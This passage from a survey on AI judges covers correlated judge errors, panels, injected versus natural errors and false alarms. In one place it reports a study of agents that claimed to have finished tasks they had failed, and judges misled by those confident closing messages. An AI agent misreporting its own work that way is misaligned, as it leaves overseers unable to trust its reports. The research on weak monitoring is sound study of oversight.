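Some of the labels are open to dispute. In one mathematics problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and multiplied them until the product matched. The researchers call this a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory the problem was meant to test. But the matching product proves the answer is right, so a judge could reasonably accept the solution. Only one expert labeled each solution, and the same expert reviewed the labels, so it is also hard to say how many of the judges' misses were clear mistakes.

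### Do panels of judges help?

Several judges could catch errors that one judge misses, but only if they don't all miss the same ones. In this example with invented numbers, each judge misses 30% of errors and flags 10% of sound answers. The table shows the results for a panel of three.

| The panel flags an answer if | Independent mistakes: missed | Independent mistakes: false alarms | Identical mistakes: missed | Identical mistakes: false alarms |
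|---|---|---|---|---|
| any judge flags it | 2.7% | 27.1% | 30% | 10% |
| at least two flag it | 21.6% | 2.8% | 30% | 10% |
| all three flag it | 65.7% | 0.1% | 30% | 10% |

Three judges that make identical mistakes are no better than one. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote reduces both misses and false alarms, while a panel that acts on any single flag misses very little but raises many more false alarms.

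For averaged scores, a short formula shows how quickly shared mistakes remove the benefit. If the errors of $K$ equally good judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is as reliable as that of

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With eight judges and $\rho=0.3$, this gives 2.6. Adding more judges of the same kind could never take it above $1/\rho$, or 3.3.

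The top small judges in *SLMJury* shared most of their mistakes, so combining them barely helped. The best panel of three reached 89.61%, 0.06 points above the best single judge. Letting judges criticise one another's verdicts before a final vote made them worse. The best debate scored 0.8 points below the same model working alone, apparently because a judge that had been right could change its verdict after seeing a confident wrong one.

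*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) tested panels of much stronger models on 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human reviewer's did. But a panel of eight models from different families did only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers'.

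All eight reviews combined still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised. If the models' omissions were independent, each model would have had to miss 87% to 91% of the weaknesses to leave that many. More likely, some weaknesses were hard for all of the models to find.

This figure does not measure how often known errors are missed, because a reviewer's complaint can be trivial or wrong. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) notes that the study measured agreement with recorded human judgments, not scientific truth. By contrast, King and Worthington (2026) compared the quality of whole reviews in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, and rated AI reviews above those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. The two results are compatible, since a review can be better overall and still miss a point that another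 reviewer would raise.

Discussion didn't restore the models' independence. According to Newsroom America, their ratings moved closer together when they read one another's reviews, but no closer to human ratings. Nine models then took the role of final decision-maker. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when given AI reviews, but on only 5.8% when given human reviews. Mueller reports that none of six attempted remedies, including more varied models and prompts that discouraged conformity, both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

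Stronger judges may even make panels less varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Garg, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they chose wrong answers at random on four-option questions, they would agree 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Part of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer keys, since accurate models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. But if the models really do share mistakes, replacing three mediocre judges with three excellent ones would reduce the number of errors while leaving less disagreement to help detect those that remain.

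Other tests found more variety among judges. Peng and colleagues' three leading judges made mostly different mistakes when applying clear criteria to reports and coding records. In Ren and colleagues' work on shortcuts, a panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions and a single judge on 71.6%. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, found that models were "surprisingly uncorrelated" in which ones they caught. Current models found nearly all of its first set of errors, so the test became useful only after subtler errors, some of them deletions, replaced them.

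The difference may come from the judges' tasks. When a paper has ten separate faults, two models can easily pick different ones, so pooling their reports helps. An overall score depends on a sense of what makes a paper good, which models with similar training may well share. The psychology test didn't measure false alarms, though, and a panel that pools every complaint also includes the mistaken ones.

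## Whether injected errors stand in for the errors models make

A developer usually wants to know how many of a model's own mistakes a judge will miss. A test with injected errors gives a good estimate only if judges find those errors about as hard to catch as the model's own, and there are several reasons to doubt that. The supposedly faulty copy may contain no error, or the error may be harmless, too obvious, or unlike anything a model would write.

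Researchers inject errors because natural ones are hard to collect. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues needed an estimated 200 hours to label five models' comments on student programs. *Tricky²* (2026), a set of programs with injected bugs, calls it infeasible to collect models' natural coding faults at scale, because researchers often lack access to the code or can't tell where it came from. Russell reports that real failures at MagicSchool were so rare that random samples of its traffic contained too few to be useful.

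### A false gap between Turkish and English

The false gap Ballı found between Turkish and English arose in a comparison of three judges. For each Turkish passage, DeepSeek wrote one answer faithful to the passage and one that contradicted it, and the judges had to pick the faithful one. The English pairs came from HaluEval, an existing benchmark. One judge, GLM, chose correctly about 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English.

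The usual checks all supported this 32-point gap. It appeared with 50 Turkish items and remained with 500, where the 95% confidence interval for GLM's accuracy was 60% to 68%. Ballı also found a plausible cause, since an earlier GLM model had trained mostly on Chinese and English text. In a controlled experiment, GLM's accuracy rose from 61% to 100% when Gemini wrote the Turkish answers instead of DeepSeek, which suggested that GLM had particular trouble with DeepSeek's falsehoods.

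Then Ballı read about twenty of DeepSeek's answers and found no proper wrong answers. By Ballı's count, 81% were the start of a pleasantry such as "Of course", cut off mid-word. Another 12% repeated the correct answer, which left the judge nothing to choose between, and the rest were other fragments.

The cause was a five-token limit that Ballı's program applied to both DeepSeek's verdicts and the answers it wrote. Five tokens is enough for a verdict of "A" or "B" but too few for a written answer. Gemini's answers went through separate code with no such limit. Ballı raised the limit for written answers to 300 tokens and told the models to leave out pleasantries. After that, 98.8% of DeepSeek's wrong answers were usable, and GLM chose correctly on all 80 items in the new test.

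The same fault distorted a second result. Ballı also asked judges to choose between a plain answer and the same answer with a bullet point in front. DeepSeek usually chose the plain version when answers were one or two words long, but it chose the bulleted version 81% of the time when they were longer than 15 words. DeepSeek does seem to have a formatting preference, but the short answers had reversed its direction.

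None of the checks could have exposed the fault, because they covered only the judges' verdicts, not the items. Taking a larger sample from a broken program makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

### What a string comparison can check

A program that makes errors by a fixed rule is much easier to audit. Let $T$ be the rule, such as "replace the first number in the sentence". For every pair, the experimenter can check that

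$$a_i^*=T(a_i)\quad\text{and}\quad a_i^*\neq a_i.$$

Ballı tried this on 50 Turkish sentences containing numbers and deliberately made the program skip the change in 20 of them. Comparing each sentence with its supposedly faulty copy flagged all 20 skipped changes and none of the 30 real ones, without a model or a human reader.

When a model writes the error, it can't be checked by rerunning a rule. A string comparison would still have found the 12% of Ballı's items that repeated the correct answer, and that alone should have raised suspicion. But it would have missed the cut-off pleasantries, because they differed from the correct answers. Someone still has to read the text to know whether it is a complete, false answer, though highlighting the differences, as the FBI team did for its reviewers, makes the reading quicker.

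Even when fixed rules inject the errors, comparing the altered text with the original shows only that the text changed. The comparison catches cases where nothing was changed, but it doesn't catch harmless changes, such as one that turns "about 50 people" into "about 51 people" or one that produces an equivalent mutant, a program that behaves like the original. Farrow and colleagues needed clinicians to look for harmless changes, and the clinicians often disagreed.

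Fixed rules also produce fewer kinds of error, as Ballı concedes. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) makes faulty copies by cutting off the end of an answer, shuffling its sentences, changing its numbers, removing names or repeating sentences. KC acknowledges that these edits don't cover softer factual errors or fluent falsehoods, which are the errors a developer is likely to worry about most. Simple rules can also leave an answer unchanged without warning. The rule for names looks partly for capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have, and the rule for numbers does nothing to an answer that has none. A string comparison between the copy and the original would catch those cases.

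For model-written errors, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each condition before calculating anything. If a share $p$ of the items is bad, the number a reader needs to see at least one of them with probability $C$ is

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With $C=0.99$, finding at least one bad item takes a sample of 13 items if 30% are bad, 44 if 10% are, and 228 if only 2% are. Reading a small sample will therefore expose a broken program like Ballı's but probably not a few bad items. A few bad items can still matter, since in *RTLReviewBench* just three flawed items accounted for all the apparent misses from one source.

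### Errors that are too obvious or unrealistic

Models sometimes leave text in a program that reveals the error they inserted. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) found examples in DebugBench, whose bugs came from GPT-4. One program had a comment reading "Here is the bug", and another assigned the text "bug introduction" to a variable. A judge could catch these bugs without understanding the code. The researchers got better results by training a model on faulty and corrected versions of human-written programs and having it write only the lines to change.

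Experimenters can also make errors too hard to find, for instance by asking for bugs that a model critic has missed, as OpenAI did. Experimenters largely choose how hard the injected errors are, so a miss rate of 40% on one set doesn't imply a miss rate near 40% on a model's own mistakes.

In a narrow task, researchers can measure how closely injected errors match the errors models make. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) made this comparison for three models doing multiplication. With enough samples, the injector reproduced 95% to 99% of the models' errors exactly. This is weak evidence of a match, because an injector that tried every possible wrong number would reproduce them all. The researchers therefore also checked how often the injector produced each error. It gave a probability above 15% to the model's exact mistake in 70% of cases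 for Qwen2.5, but in only 30% for Gemma 3. Training on the injected errors still didn't teach the models to correct themselves, so even a close match may not be enough for learning to carry over from injected errors to a model's own.

Prose has no such list of possible errors. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for made-up citations, compared real fabrications with synthetic ones by title length, number of authors and year. It found no clear difference for six of nine kinds, but it had only about 5 to 20 real examples of each kind and does not claim that real and synthetic fabrications are equivalent. GPT-5.1 detected 85% of the fake citations made by altering entries and 66% of those generated by a language model, so how a fake is made seems to affect how easily a judge catches it.

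The best evidence in favour of injected errors comes from training. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector only on false statements that a model had injected into peer reviews, then tested it on 1,161 unaltered conference reviews. People had found 20 false statements in these reviews, and the detector caught all 20, though with so few cases the true catch rate could be as low as 83%. The detector also had a false alarm rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, it wrongly flagged about 250 sound reviews, and only about 7% of its flags were right. The test also used errors in conference reviews rather than errors in the answers of a model under test.

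### What software testers found about mutants

Software testers have asked the same question about mutants for decades. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants made by fixed rules resembled real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. However, only one program in that study contained real faults, and researchers who repeated the work with a different tool found only a weak correlation for that program.

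Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, ran a much larger study of 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. They isolated each fix from other changes, then compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed the fault. If mutants are a good substitute, adding that test should also kill more mutants.

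It did so for 73% of the faults. Another 10% would have needed better rules for making mutants, such as one that swaps two arguments in a function call. For the remaining 17%, no obvious rule would have worked, mostly because the programmer had used a wrong algorithm and the fix was to rewrite it.

Just and colleagues also generated about 35,000 sets of tests automatically. For 182 of 194 real faults, the sets that caught the fault killed more mutants than those that missed it, by a statistically significant margin. This held even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both sets had run, so the difference wasn't just due to the better sets running more of the program.

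This is good evidence that mutants can show which of two sets of tests is better. It doesn't show that a set that kills 80% of mutants will catch 80% of real faults. Just and colleagues left equivalent mutants in their data and said they were not interpreting the absolute scores. At most, their result would support using injected errors to compare judges, and even that is uncertain.

Findings about injected faults in software may not carry over to judges, partly because tests run the program. A test that checks a function's output can expose any fault that changes that output, regardless of what the fault looks like or who made it. A judge has to recognise the error, and spotting a swapped digit takes different knowledge from spotting a misread law. A judge may also have learned the same falsehoods as the model it grades. In addition, Just and colleagues removed any test that failed on the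 corrected program, so their tests raised no false alarms on it, whereas judges raise many.

Injected errors also failed to identify the best judge of real programs in Amin and colleagues' study. DeepSeek judged real programs best but was worse than Claude and GPT-5.2 at telling inserted faults from harmless edits. The finding about wrong algorithms probably carries over, though, because a small edit to a good answer can't easily produce one based on a misunderstanding of the question.

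### Judges tested on errors nobody injected

*Mycelium* (2026), a study of tests for made-up content, distinguishes natural errors from synthetic errors, which the experimenter creates, and from semi-natural errors, which a model makes under conditions chosen to provoke them. It warns that results on synthetic errors may not transfer to natural ones.

In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) had already made the stronger claim that artificial mistakes "cannot evaluate error detection in realistic settings". Their benchmark, ReaLMistake, has 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 to three tasks designed to make models fail, so its errors are semi-natural by the definition in *Mycelium*. Fourteen academics and graduate students labelled the answers, and a second person checked each label. The table shows the share of wrong answers that two judges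 and a group of experts caught.

| Task | Wrong answers by | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a mathematics problem to order | GPT-4 | 60% | 36% | 82% |
| Checking a claim against evidence | GPT-4 | 12% | 39% | 96% |
| Deciding whether a question is answerable | GPT-4 | 13% | 26% | 86% |
| Writing a mathematics problem to order | Llama 2 | 87% | 73% | 97% |
| Checking a claim against evidence | Llama 2 | 55% | 33% | 100% |
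| Deciding whether a question is answerable | Llama 2 | 62% | 13% | 100% |

GPT-4 caught far fewer of the errors made by an earlier version of itself than of those made by Llama 2. Claude caught more of GPT-4's errors than of Llama 2's on two of the three tasks, which suggests that GPT-4's errors weren't just subtler. Both judges are long out of date, but blind spots shared between a judge and the model it judges would explain this result, and errors injected into correct answers might never reveal them.

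The fairest comparisons use injected and natural errors in the same kind of material. In both *RTLReviewBench* and a study by Crupi and colleagues, judges missed more natural bugs than injected ones, though part of the gap in the latter study came from how the researchers chose the functions to alter.

Jain and colleagues found even higher miss rates on natural errors. They had 14 models comment on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, and had the same models judge whether each comment was valid. People labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid, because they gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't there. Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but less than 25% of the invalid ones.

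A judge with those rates, accepting 96% of valid comments and catching 25% of invalid ones, would be right about 91% of the time, while one that approved every comment would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception, catching 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepting only 83.8% of the valid ones. Subtracting the share of valid comments it rejected from the share of invalid comments it caught gives Gemini 37 points, compared with 21 for the first judge, so Gemini was better at telling valid comments from invalid ones. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, up from 19.2% with a majority vote.

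This is much worse than judges' results on most code mutants, but the task is also harder. The judge has to understand the student's program, the diagnosis and the suggested repair, and the diagnosis can be right even when the repair is wrong.

### A judge whose warnings nobody used

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of conversations, human reviewers confirmed nine recurring problems, of which the automated quality check had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, none of which the check had caught. One kind of defect was failing to place an order after the customer had confirmed it.

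These figures describe the release gate, not the judge. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the judge's scores. The judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of those notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the confirmation step, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its rubric had only two other headings, intent and personalisation.

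The notes don't give a catch rate either, because Zhang and colleagues counted them without checking them against human labels, so many could be false alarms. Two people read 80 of the agent's conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%), while the judge had noted a possible bug in 57% of the 220. Both people may have missed some defects, and the 80 conversations may differ from the 220. The customers were also simulated, and they made difficult requests more often than real customers would. So the study is better evidence of a badly connected system than of how many errors judges overlook.

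*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives clearer evidence about judges of agents. It studied agents that said they had finished a task when the records showed they had failed. Across five judges and five prompts, no AUROC exceeded 0.65 on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, even when the judges had the full task specification. AUROC is the chance that a judge ranks a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so 0.5 is guessing. The judges seemed to rely on the agents' confident closing messages. Mohammadi's best setup, by contrast, caught every scripted fault that left the agent's reply unchanged, but those faults broke a fixed written procedure that the judge could follow line by line.

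These results suggest that natural errors are usually harder for judges to catch than the injected errors used in most tests. The size of the difference is uncertain because few studies used both kinds of error on the same task, and the people who label natural errors also miss some.

### When most flags are false

MagicSchool worried instead that its judges were reporting failures that weren't there. Over six months, they recorded 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model confirmed only 6% of them. When a supplier upgraded one judge model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers had not become worse.

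On a test set of 2,482 ordinary model responses to risky prompts, the company's changes to its judges cut total flags from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43.

The judges' perfect score on 570 deliberately severe failures is weak evidence of how well they catch subtler errors. The team kept a severe case only if people and several model judges agreed that it was a failure, which removed the cases that judges were likely to miss. Russell describes the result as coverage of obvious failures, not an estimate of how many real failures the judges catch.

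Jain and colleagues' judges approved too much and MagicSchool's flagged too much, but one judge can do both. When faulty outputs are rare, even a low false alarm rate produces more false flags than true ones. Let $c$ be the share of faulty outputs the judge catches, $f$ its false alarm rate and $\pi$ the share of outputs that are faulty. Then

$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{c\,\pi}{c\,\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

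The table uses a judge that catches 85% of faulty outputs and flags 3% of good ones, which is better than most of the judges in these studies.

| Faulty outputs | Faulty outputs flagged, per 10,000 | Good outputs flagged, per 10,000 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,250 | 150 | 97% |
| 5% | 425 | 285 | 60% |
| 1% | 85 | 297 | 22% |
| 0.1% | about 9 | about 300 | 3% |

The first row is like a test with one faulty copy for each clean answer. The judge looks excellent there, but if 1% of outputs were faulty, most of an analyst's time checking its flags would go to false alarms. In that case, cutting its false-alarm rate from 3% to 0.3% would raise the share of correct flags from 22% to 74%, while catching every faulty output would raise it only to 25%.

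The clean answers in a test can also be unrepresentative. Experimenters choose them because they are clearly good, but ordinary outputs include awkward and borderline answers, which a judge is probably more likely to flag. A false alarm rate measured on clean answers may therefore be lower than the rate on ordinary outputs.

Developers can also use a judge's flags to estimate how many outputs are faulty. If the judge flags a share $r$ of all outputs, rearranging the same quantities gives

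$$\hat\pi=\frac{r-f}{c-f}.$$

Zhang and colleagues take this correction from medical screening, where it is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The denominator is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. This is zero for a judge that can't tell good outputs from bad ones, or for a gate that never flags anything, so the correction gives no estimate in either case.

The estimate also depends on which errors were used to measure $c$. Suppose a judge flags 5% of outputs and has a false alarm rate of 3%. If it catches 85% of errors, as it did in a test with injected errors, about 2.4% of outputs are faulty. If it catches only 40% of the model's natural errors, about 5.4% are faulty, more than twice as many.

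Jain and colleagues estimated each judge's rates from human labels instead of injected errors. With labelled comments from five models, they could predict the share of another model's comments that were valid to within 1.2 percentage points. Their method assumes that a judge catches the same share of errors whichever model made them. That worked on their data, but GPT-4's results in ReaLMistake show that the share can differ widely between models.
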